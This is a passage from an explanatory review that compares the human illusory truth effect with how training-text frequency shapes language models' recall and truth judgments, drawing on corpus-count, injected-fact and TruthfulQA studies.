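Psychologists have often treated the illusory truth effect as an error, partly because their experiments repeat true and false statements equally often. Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on ease can be reasonable in ordinary life. They use a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they set the bar at doing better than chance. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

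P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements a person has encountered, and assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). Under these assumptions, fluency is a better guide to truth than chance whenever more than half of those statements are true.

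In their example, 90% of the statements are true and people answer "true" to 60% of them, roughly the rate Unkelbach and Stahl observed for repeated statements. People are then right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). This is better than chance, but always answering "true" would be right 90% of the time. The calculation is therefore a better argument for trusting statements people have encountered before than for trusting ease. If true and false statements became equally fluent, ease could not help people tell them apart.

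Ease can signal truth even when most of what people read is false, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A question such as the height of the Cheops pyramid has one true answer and countless false ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 texts give the correct height, while the other 60 are spread over 30 wrong figures, with two texts for each. Someone who read them all would meet the correct figure twenty times as often as any wrong one, and so would find it easier to process.

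The argument fails when the errors agree. If all 60 mistaken texts give the same wrong height, that height becomes more familiar. A false claim that sources all state in the same way is a coherent falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge this exception, saying that true statements should prevail "unless a specific falsehood is established". They offer little direct evidence on how often this happens. They cite the low error rates of encyclopedias, including a comparison in which fewer than 2% of statements in Wikipedia and a cancer database were inaccurate. Those figures show little about rumours, advertising or political slogans, where people have reasons to repeat the same falsehood.

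People can learn to treat ease as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained some participants on statements whose truth they knew, with the false ones in easily readable colours and the true ones in faint colours. These participants were then more likely to call unfamiliar statements true when the colours were *less* readable. The reversal extended to repetition, with participants judging repeated statements less likely to be true. Unkelbach concluded that people normally associate ease with truth because the two usually occur together in their experience.

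Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, found that participants reversed the association between ease and truth less readily when the training used repeated statements than when it used colour contrast. This suggests that the two kinds of ease are not fully interchangeable, contrary to the simplest version of the fluency account. The effect of repetition also depends on the question people are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make people more likely to judge information fake, which would be odd if ease simply made everything about a statement seem better.

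### Why prediction tracks frequency

A language model in pretraining has no feeling of ease to interpret, but its training objective links its probabilities directly to frequency. Pretraining minimises average surprisal, also known as cross-entropy. Suppose that the same opening words appear 100 times in the training text, and that claim A follows 70 times and a rival claim B follows 30 times. If a model gives A the probability p and B the probability 1 − p, its average surprisal is

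L(p) = −0.7 × log₂(p) − 0.3 × log₂(1 − p)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), or p = 0.7. The best prediction therefore gives each claim a probability equal to its share of the text, a result known as frequency matching.

At this point A has a surprisal of about 0.51 bits and B about 1.74 bits, for an average of 0.88. If a model gave A a probability of 0.99, the average would rise to about 2 bits, because each copy of B would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The same is true even if A is true and every copy of B is a mistake, because the formula depends only on each claim's share of the copies.

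The answer a user sees also depends on how the program turns probabilities into text. If it samples, it produces A in about 70% of replies and B in about 30%. If it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable continuation, it produces A every time, so a user who asks repeatedly can't tell that the training text was divided between A and B. The replies are then all correct or all wrong, depending on whether A is true.

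Reber and Unkelbach mention that people often behave more like the sampling program. If one answer is right in 75% of cases, people tend to choose it about 75% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. Psychologists call this probability matching. The numbers resemble those in frequency matching, but probability matching describes choices between answers, whereas the model's 0.7 and 0.3 are probabilities before a program has chosen an answer.

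The pyramid example gives the same result for a model as for a reader. With scattered errors, the correct height gets a probability of 0.4 and each wrong figure gets 0.02, so greedy decoding gives the correct height. If the 60 errors agree, the wrong height gets 0.6 and greedy decoding gives that instead. A model that only matched frequencies would correct for independent mistakes but not for a popular misconception.

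In frequency matching, the best prediction depends on each continuation's share of the text, not the number of copies. Seven copies of A and three of B lead to the same best prediction as 700,000 and 300,000. The number of copies still matters in practice, since a handful may change the weights too little for the model to get close to that prediction. If the copies of B stay fixed, each doubling of A adds one bit to the difference between their ideal surprisals. This looks a little like the diminishing returns in people's ratings, but in the model it requires a competing continuation. Without one, A's ideal probability is 1 whether the text contains one copy or a thousand.

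The phrase "the same opening words" also matters. Suppose that forum posts contain 60 copies of A and 10 of B, while textbooks contain 10 of A and 20 of B. The totals are still 70 and 30, but if the opening words reveal which kind of text it is, the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.86 in a forum post and 0.33 in a textbook. Greedy decoding would then produce A in the forum post and B in the textbook. A model can thus predict a misconception where people usually repeat it and the correct claim where they usually correct it.

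Real networks also depart from this ideal because they use the same weights for many contexts, so text about related facts can shift the probabilities of A and B. Fine-tuning then changes these probabilities for reasons unrelated to how often each claim appeared. Frequency matching is best understood as the target of pretraining for a given context, and only experiments can show how closely a finished model follows it.

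### How far surprisal resembles fluency

Fluency and low surprisal share some causes. Repetition and familiar wording both increase a person's fluency and usually lower a model's surprisal. A rhyme probably makes the last word of a saying easier to predict as well as easier to read. Neither measure separates a claim from its wording, so an often-repeated falsehood can be more fluent and less surprising than an awkwardly worded truth. Both measures are useful guides to truth only if the true claim is more common than each competing claim.

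The resemblance is weaker for effort. People usually read fluent text faster, but a standard language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, predictable or not, so low surprisal does not mean that the text took less work. Print colour has no counterpart in a model that receives only tokens, because the tokens are the same whether the text is red or yellow.

People and models differ most in how they produce a truth rating. According to the fluency account, a person notices a feeling of ease and interprets it as evidence about the statement. A model that receives a statement and the question "Is this true?" computes the probabilities of possible replies, such as "true" and "false", so its rating is another prediction, made from a different input. A model could complete the saying about apples and doctors and still reject it when asked if it is true, because its training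 text also contains medical advice and discussions of whether the saying is right.

Surprisal could still influence truth ratings indirectly. If predictable statements in the training text were usually true, a network that internally represented predictability could use it to predict the word "true" after a question. Training could then strengthen that connection, much as people, on Unkelbach's account, learn from experience that ease tends to accompany truth. But the training objective does not guarantee that the network learns this connection, and a correlation between surprisal and truth ratings would not be enough to show that it had, because frequent claims also tend to have more supporting evidence in the text.

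### What each account predicts for models

The accounts lead to different expectations about the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F. Under frequency matching, adding copies of the claim to the training text should raise the probability of "450" in similar contexts and lower that of "350". Doubling the copies of both the 450 and 350 claims should change little once the model has learned them well. The added text directly affects what the model produces and which number it gives the higher probability. The model's truth rating should change only to the extent that this text also changes which answers are likely after questions about truth.

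If surprisal plays the role of fluency, the rating should instead follow how predictable the statement itself is. The model should rate a statement as truer when it is reworded in a more common way or when a copy appears earlier in the prompt, even though neither change adds evidence. By analogy with Unkelbach's experiment, a prompt full of examples in which the predictable statements are false might reverse the effect. Repetition should raise the ratings even of statements the model can already identify as false if a fluency-conditional process is at work, but not if the model consistently uses its knowledge first.

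A referential account would give more weight to connections between texts. A thousand copies of one sentence should raise a model's truth rating of the claim less than a thousand varied documents that connect the higher temperature to recipes, oven design and bakery costs. The varied documents should also affect ratings of statements that appear in none of them, for instance by raising the rating for the claim that bakery ovens wear out early. Identical copies could make the sentence extremely predictable without having this wider effect.

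Warnings in the training text would distinguish familiarity from frequency matching. Suppose that every copy of the cake claim follows the words "It is a myth that". If a model, like Begg's participants, retained the claim but lost the link to its source, it would later rate the claim as truer when the warning was absent. Under frequency matching, the warning is part of the context, so the copies should mainly raise the claim's probability after similar warnings and raise it only a little in an ordinary recipe.

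## Fact frequency and recall in models: corpus counts and injected facts

Frequency matching describes how an ideal model would treat a claim, and researchers have tested how closely real models come to it. Some count how often a fact appears in a model's training text and then question the trained model. Others add invented facts to the training text a chosen number of times and observe the effect. Both kinds of study mostly measure recall, meaning that the model produces the fact or gives the right answer a high probability. A fact in these studies is usually a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, birthplace and Florence.

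### How to count a fact

Writers can state Dante's birthplace in many ways, so a search for one fixed sentence would miss most mentions. Researchers therefore count the documents that name both the subject and the object of a fact, here Dante and Florence, assuming that many of them also state the relation. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for 2.1 terabytes of training text using an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. To check the counts, they read one of the counted documents for each of 300 quiz questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% contained nothing useful.

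Co-occurrence counts also include documents that mention both terms without asserting the fact. An article about Dante's exile from Florence adds to the count for his birthplace, and an article that denies a claim adds as much as one that asserts it. Denials hardly matter for Dante, since nobody disputes where he came from, but a count of pages that mention both cakes and 450 °F would include every warning against baking cakes at that temperature.

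Searching for text strings takes less computation than entity linking, but it confuses things that share a name and misses indirect references. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that an article may also call "Buffalo" or "the team". They labelled mentions in English Wikipedia by combining its hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved this way mentioned the right entity, even when they retrieved many. With a search for the exact official name, precision fell to 84%. Adding nicknames and ignoring capital letters brought in so many false matches that it fell to 27%.

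A count over a whole corpus still does not show which text a model had processed by a given point in training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They reconstructed the batches of text in the order the model processed them and counted within those batches.

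Most companies keep their training text secret, so researchers often use a substitute, such as views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Page views can mislead if interest in a subject jumps after the company has collected its text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Greenland as an example and excludes all views after 2024 for this reason. Researchers can also use counts from a public corpus, which are probably a good substitute. When Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora, the questions with many relevant documents in one usually had many in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

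### Early results on rare and common facts

Kandpal and colleagues asked several families of models quiz questions and grouped the questions by their number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On average, its accuracy rose roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

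The researchers found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. But those people could see a passage containing the answer, so the comparison shows only that the rare questions were not harder to understand. They may still have been harder to answer from memory.

A second experiment tested whether relevant documents cause the higher accuracy. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document relevant to them and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. The deletion removed about 30% of the training text, and the second model was slightly worse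 in general, so a little of the drop may not be due to the missing facts. Still, the experiment provides much stronger evidence than a correlation would that relevant documents improve accuracy.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity by page views instead of document counts. Its 14,000 questions covered subjects ranging from famous to obscure. For almost every kind of relation, models did better on popular subjects, and the correlation between popularity and accuracy was stronger for large models (about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 then available) than for small ones (about 0.1). Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion, 20 billion and roughly 175 billion parameters scored 15%, 16% and 19%.

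Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer a person's country from their name, and if it answers "red" to every question about colours, it will sometimes be right. Accuracy on such relations was fairly high and varied little with popularity. A study that pools all relations can therefore underestimate how much recall depends on frequency when a fact can't be guessed.

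These studies show that models often fail on rare facts. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked at what models answer instead and found that the wrong answer was often a word that appears with the subject more often than the right one does. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "La Promesse was created in". The model answered France, although the film is Belgian. In the training text, 3,420 documents mention the film together with France, and only 87 mention it with Belgium. The model also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the expected answer was Nokia.

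In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share reached 95% when the right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, but that is weak evidence that the model prefers words that often appear with the subject, because nearly any wrong word would then appear with it more often than the right one. Mistakes where the right answer ranked about second in co-occurrence are stronger evidence. Only one or two words could have ranked higher, yet the model picked one of them in 15% of these mistakes, far more often than if its wrong answers had been random.

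Kang and Choi also built a method that ignores the sentence and picks, from the possible answers for a relation, the one that appears most often with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. A correct answer can therefore be weak evidence that a model has learned the relation. Further training on the facts raised overall accuracy, but models still did worst on the ones that were rare in pretraining.

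### Newer models and finer counts

Models have since become much larger, and frequency still predicts what they recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For the 16 models best suited to comparison, the scores roughly followed this curve:

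quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives 0.25 for a topic with 1,000 works and 0.46 for one with 100,000. Ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the model's size.

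The curve accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, so other factors also matter. The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for training frequency, and a topic with more works has more references to recall as well as more mentions of each. But citation counts show the same pattern. The correct references from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for one with 405 billion, which suggests that larger models can recall works that are mentioned less often. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

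When the smallest models couldn't recall a reference, they gave common names and titles instead. Eight of the nine political science references from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. A Qwen model used the surname Smith in all 24 topics.

Studies of OLMo can use counts from the actual training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. By the end, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. The correlation was already strong after the model had processed about 125 billion of its 1.7 trillion tokens.

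Frequency predicts recall of a single fact less well than the figure of 0.93 suggests, because a probability of recall describes a group of facts. Liu and colleagues also predicted recall for each fact separately, using the rule that the model recalls every fact above a certain count. With the best threshold for each language, the rule was right for 60% to 84% of facts. In English it was right for 82%, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate.

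The thresholds also differed widely, from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. One reason is that the model could recall facts in one language that appeared mostly in another in its training data. In Catalan it recalled 384 facts that fell below the threshold, and most such cases in other languages had frequent English counterparts. This happened most often with names and with relations that have few possible answers, such as continent and religion. Counting a fact in only one wording, or even only one language, can therefore miss much of a model's exposure to it.

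Gottesman and colleagues used their labelled Wikipedia to train models of up to 1 billion parameters, so they knew which facts each training step contained. The number of passages naming both a fact's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the number of passages naming only one of them. But the models forgot some facts they had earlier answered correctly, including 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. They also learned 8% of the facts that appeared ten times or fewer.

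Frequency alone therefore does not determine what a model learns or keeps. How a text refers to things may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, the models did better on those whose passages more often used both names instead of "he" or "the team". This is again a correlation, and nobody has yet rewritten the passages to test whether using the names causes the improvement.

### A frequent fact or a famous subject

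Facts that appear often in training text are usually about famous subjects, so the text also contains more of everything else about those subjects, including related facts that make an answer easier to guess. Even the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues did not fully separate the effect of a fact's frequency from the effect of this related text, because deleting every document that names both Dante and Florence also removes much of the other information about Dante.

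How often a name appears in training text can influence a model's answer. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and repeatedly asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but France appears three times as often in OLMo's training text. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often. Later they chose by position in the question, and finally they learned to compare the areas if the training text included enough examples of the task.

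The researchers then changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Since only the frequencies had changed, this is good evidence that they caused the preference. The preference also shrank during ordinary training, but models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. Versions of OLMo with up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, although some skipped a phase.

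Choosing the more familiar country is a reasonable strategy, because larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). This argument resembles Reber and Unkelbach's defence of fluency in people. But the experiment varied how often a *name* appears, not how often a text states a fact.

A subject's popularity can also lead models to make confident-looking mistakes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. For the least popular subjects, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave correct answers 5% of the time and errors of the first type 1% of the time. For the most popular subjects, these figures rose to 52% and 14%. The model had learned more about popular subjects, so it also had more related material from which to produce a wrong answer.

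*Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which covers 31 models, reports that a model is also more likely to ignore a false statement in the prompt and give its memorised answer if the subject is frequent. Gottesman and colleagues saw this tendency develop during training. They told a model, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. Early checkpoints usually repeated the false answer, but later ones did so less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had appeared together many times. This comes closer than plain recall to testing whether a model maintains a claim when contradicted, though a model that repeats "Rome" may only be continuing the pattern in its prompt.

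### Adding an invented fact during training

Researchers can avoid most of these confounds by inventing a fact and deciding how often a model encounters it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models with these passages added to the original data. Some models received each passage once, while others received it ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

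After each step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a short phrase that completed a sentence about the invented fact. This is surprisal with the sign reversed, so higher values mean better prediction. The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell, but usually not all the way back before the next exposure, so small gains accumulated. The first exposure produced the largest gain. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but models already trained on more text did not learn the new facts any faster.

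To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained t steps after its last peak:

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

If the log-probability was −12 at first, reached −8 and later fell to −10, R is 0.5, so half of the gain remains. On average, R fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

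R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

The constant a measures how fast the model forgets. Under this law, the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fast at first, then slows. The researchers call this a power law. When a log-probability falls in proportion to the logarithm of time, the probability itself falls as a power of time.

If the line continues, R eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn a fact if the gaps between its appearances are longer than this, because the gain from each exposure would be lost before the next. This would explain why models fail on rare facts even after very long training. The exact limit is an extrapolation, though, and it depends on the training setup. When the researchers reduced the batch size, the number of texts the model processes in each step, from 2,048 to 128,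 the estimated limit became dozens of times shorter.

The experiment isolates the effect of exposure well, but under unusually simple conditions, because no other text contradicted the passages about the government of Mars. Most facts in the corpus studies also had no established competing claim, since researchers took them from databases of accepted facts. The results show how a model learns undisputed claims, but not whether a frequent falsehood can displace a less frequent truth.

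### How many exposures a model needs

Ten exposures raised the probability of an invented phrase, but models need many more exposures to store large numbers of facts reliably. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented biographies and estimated how many bits the models retained. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contained about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200).

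After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up the capacity of roughly eight parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure here means any statement of the fact, in whatever words. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a large collection of web pages might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

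How much a model stores about a fact also depends strongly on the rest of its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts useless text, the models stored 20 times less about the biographies at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Adding a special marker to the start of every biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker worked like the name of a reliable website, and the models learned to prioritize marked text without being told what the marker meant.

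In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that even thousands of exposures to a fact can have almost no effect on recall. They mixed invented biographies with web text in varying proportions. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. Longer training did not remove this threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography.

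Their explanation is that a small model has to divide its limited capacity between the biographies and everything else it could learn to predict. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, the model reduces its average surprisal more by using that capacity for web text. This threshold is lower for larger models. The effect of a given number of exposures therefore depends on the model's size and the biographies' share of the data, so we can infer little from these small-model thresholds about how many exposures a large model needs for a single fact.

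People respond to far fewer repetitions than models do. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single showing produced the largest rise in truth ratings, and ratings had almost stopped rising after nine. By contrast, a model's recall can stay near zero for hundreds of exposures and then climb steeply. The curves are more alike when log-probability is used instead of recall, since the first exposure also added the most in the OLMo experiment, but neither log-probability nor recall is a truth rating.

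### Exact copies, paraphrases and new explanations

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, repeating a passage word for word raised the log-probability of test sentences more at each exposure than paraphrasing it did, even when the test sentences were reworded. But the models forgot faster after exact copies. For sentences taken directly from the passages, the forgetting constant a was 0.25 with copies and 0.21 with paraphrases at the middle stage of pretraining. About 1,100 steps after the last exposure, the overall gains from the two methods were similar.

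An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger benefit from paraphrasing, which raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the difference to batch size, which was 2,048 in the OLMo experiment and 96 in Allen-Zhu and Li's. They continued training several OLMo-2 models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical cases that were new to the models. With a batch size of 64, repeating the original texts helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply because the models overfit the exact wording. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. With larger batches, each training step contained more unrelated text, which prevented this drop and made paraphrases largely unnecessary.

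New explanations helped more than paraphrases. The researchers had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They resumed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with a batch size of 1,024. The total amount of relevant text was the same in every condition. They tested the model on facts stated in the documents and on conclusions that required combining several statements.

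| Text added to training | Log-probability of stated facts | Multiple-choice accuracy, stated facts | Multiple-choice accuracy, conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new explanations | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New explanations only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

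The model trained only on the new explanations gave the stated facts a lower log-probability than the one trained repeatedly on the original documents, yet it chose the right answer more often. The explanations also contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so the improvement did not come from a higher count of those phrases. We would expect this pattern if the referential account applied to models, although Lee and colleagues tested knowledge of the documents, not truth ratings.

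*Hubble* (2025) reports a similar split for invented biographies added to the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When a test supplied the original text around a missing detail, the larger model picked the right detail every time if it was trained on exact copies, and 89% of the time if it was trained on paraphrases. When a test supplied only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better in some test formats. Training on exact copies seems to tie a fact to its original wording, which helps only when the test includes that wording.

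The difference is larger when a task requires a model to use the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained the model either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples. They then asked, for example, whether a zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. After training on repeated statements, the model often repeated the fact without answering the question. Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the graders accepted such answers than when they required the right conclusion. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Repeating the same statement many more times did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact.

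Training on repeated statements also made the model forget facts it had learned earlier. After learning 20 facts one after another, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had all used varied examples. A further experiment showed that forgetting depended on how the *later* facts were taught. If those came as repeated statements, the model answered only 8% to 9% of questions about an earlier fact correctly, even one it had learned from varied examples. These experiments fine-tuned the model on one fact at a time, with no ordinary text mixed in, so forgetting was probably much more severe than in pretraining.

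Even when the model had forgotten a fact so fully that it failed every question about it, the original statement typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The model still gave the sentence about zorvathine a much higher probability than it had before training, but could no longer answer any of the questions about the metal. The researchers did not test whether the model would rate the sentence as true. A person who found a statement familiar in this way would probably rate it as truer than a new one.

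## Familiar statements and popular misconceptions: what models judge true

Studies of recall test whether a model can supply a fact. To get closer to the human rating task, researchers give the model a complete statement and ask whether it is true. They record either a one-word answer or the probability the model assigns to the reply "True", called P(True).

### One fact, two sentences

Name frequency seems to affect these judgments. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with relations that hold in both directions. If the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, then Raul has a sibling named Diego, so anyone who accepts one sentence should accept the other. The researchers counted names in OLMo's training text and chose pairs with one very common name (at least 100,000 mentions) and one rare one (at most 1,000). They asked a 32-billion-parameter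 OLMo model yes-or-no questions about both versions of each fact.

The model accepted 71% of about 1,000 marriages when the question named the famous spouse first, but 45% when it named the obscure spouse first. For siblings, the figures were 79% and 68%. The order made no significant difference when both names were common, and almost none for places that share a border. Llama and Qwen models showed a similar asymmetry.

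He and colleagues suggest that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, so the training text contains more sentences that lead from the famous name to the obscure one. They counted names rather than sentences, so this remains a conjecture. The test also included only true facts, so a model that was more inclined to answer "yes" after a famous name would produce the same figures without recognising more facts. Adding false marriages to the test would distinguish this response bias from a better ability to tell true facts from false ones.

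### Conclusions a model already accepts

In an earlier paper, *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's judgment of a statement's truth affects its reasoning. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a conclusion follows from a premise. They first asked each model whether the conclusion alone was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they called the conclusion attested, assuming that the training text probably supported it.

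They then replaced what the premise said with something random. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The models were about twice as likely to say that the conclusion followed if they had already judged the conclusion itself true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). A few of these answers were right, because about one in ten of the random premises supported the conclusion by chance. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

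GPT-3.5 accepted fewer valid inferences when researchers replaced the names in them, although the logic was unchanged. It accepted 92% with the original people and places, 67% with rare names of the same kind, and 55% with common ones. The model had apparently been relying on facts about the original people and places as well as on the premise.

When names were replaced with labels such as "location X", the models relied more on word frequency. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the premise used a rarer verb phrase than the conclusion. This shortcut often works because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply. For example, "sprint" implies "run", but not the reverse.

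Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They are also only indirect evidence about repetition, because claims were labeled "attested" based on the model's own judgment, not a count of its training text. The experiment shows that a claim a model judges true can distort its later judgments, but not that the claim's frequency led the model to judge it true.

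### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

If models judge claims by how often they appear in training text, they should be especially prone to popular misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability under the distribution of the model's training text. A model that fits this text better should then produce more imitative falsehoods, even as it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes.

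To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested one batch on GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently got right and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access scored 94% on a sample of them.

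Larger models generally did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The scoring explains part of this, since it counted evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful as long as they were not false. But larger models also did worse when Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to fixed true and false answers, which left no room for evasion.

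The phrasing of the questions was probably not the problem either, since paraphrasing the questions changed scores little. When the researchers edited one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than small ones. But the researchers did not count how often the false answers appeared in the training text. They assumed that popular misconceptions were frequent there, so the link to repetition is plausible but unmeasured.

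Inverse scaling has since ended. In early 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to improve with scale even in models that have only been pretrained. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, as close to human performance on a version of the benchmark with two answer choices. This is compatible with frequency matching, since a larger model may be better at recognising the contexts in which people usually correct a superstition. Newer models may also have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021.

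*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version with the questions hidden. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so picking the odd one out was a good strategy. The benchmark's creators introduced the two-answer version to prevent this, though they found little sign that models had been exploiting the flaw.

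The two-answer version also contains clues to the correct answer. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, used a classifier given only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how much it hedged. Without the question, the classifier chose correctly 68.9% of the time, largely because 25% of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. At the time, 16 of the 18 models on one TruthfulQA leaderboard scored below 68.9%, although the leaderboard measures answers to the questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

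Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of the 790 and largely preserved the ranking of 14 open models (rank correlation 0.915). The test therefore seems more useful for ranking models than for measuring how often a current model accepts misconceptions.

### Changing the wording of a statement

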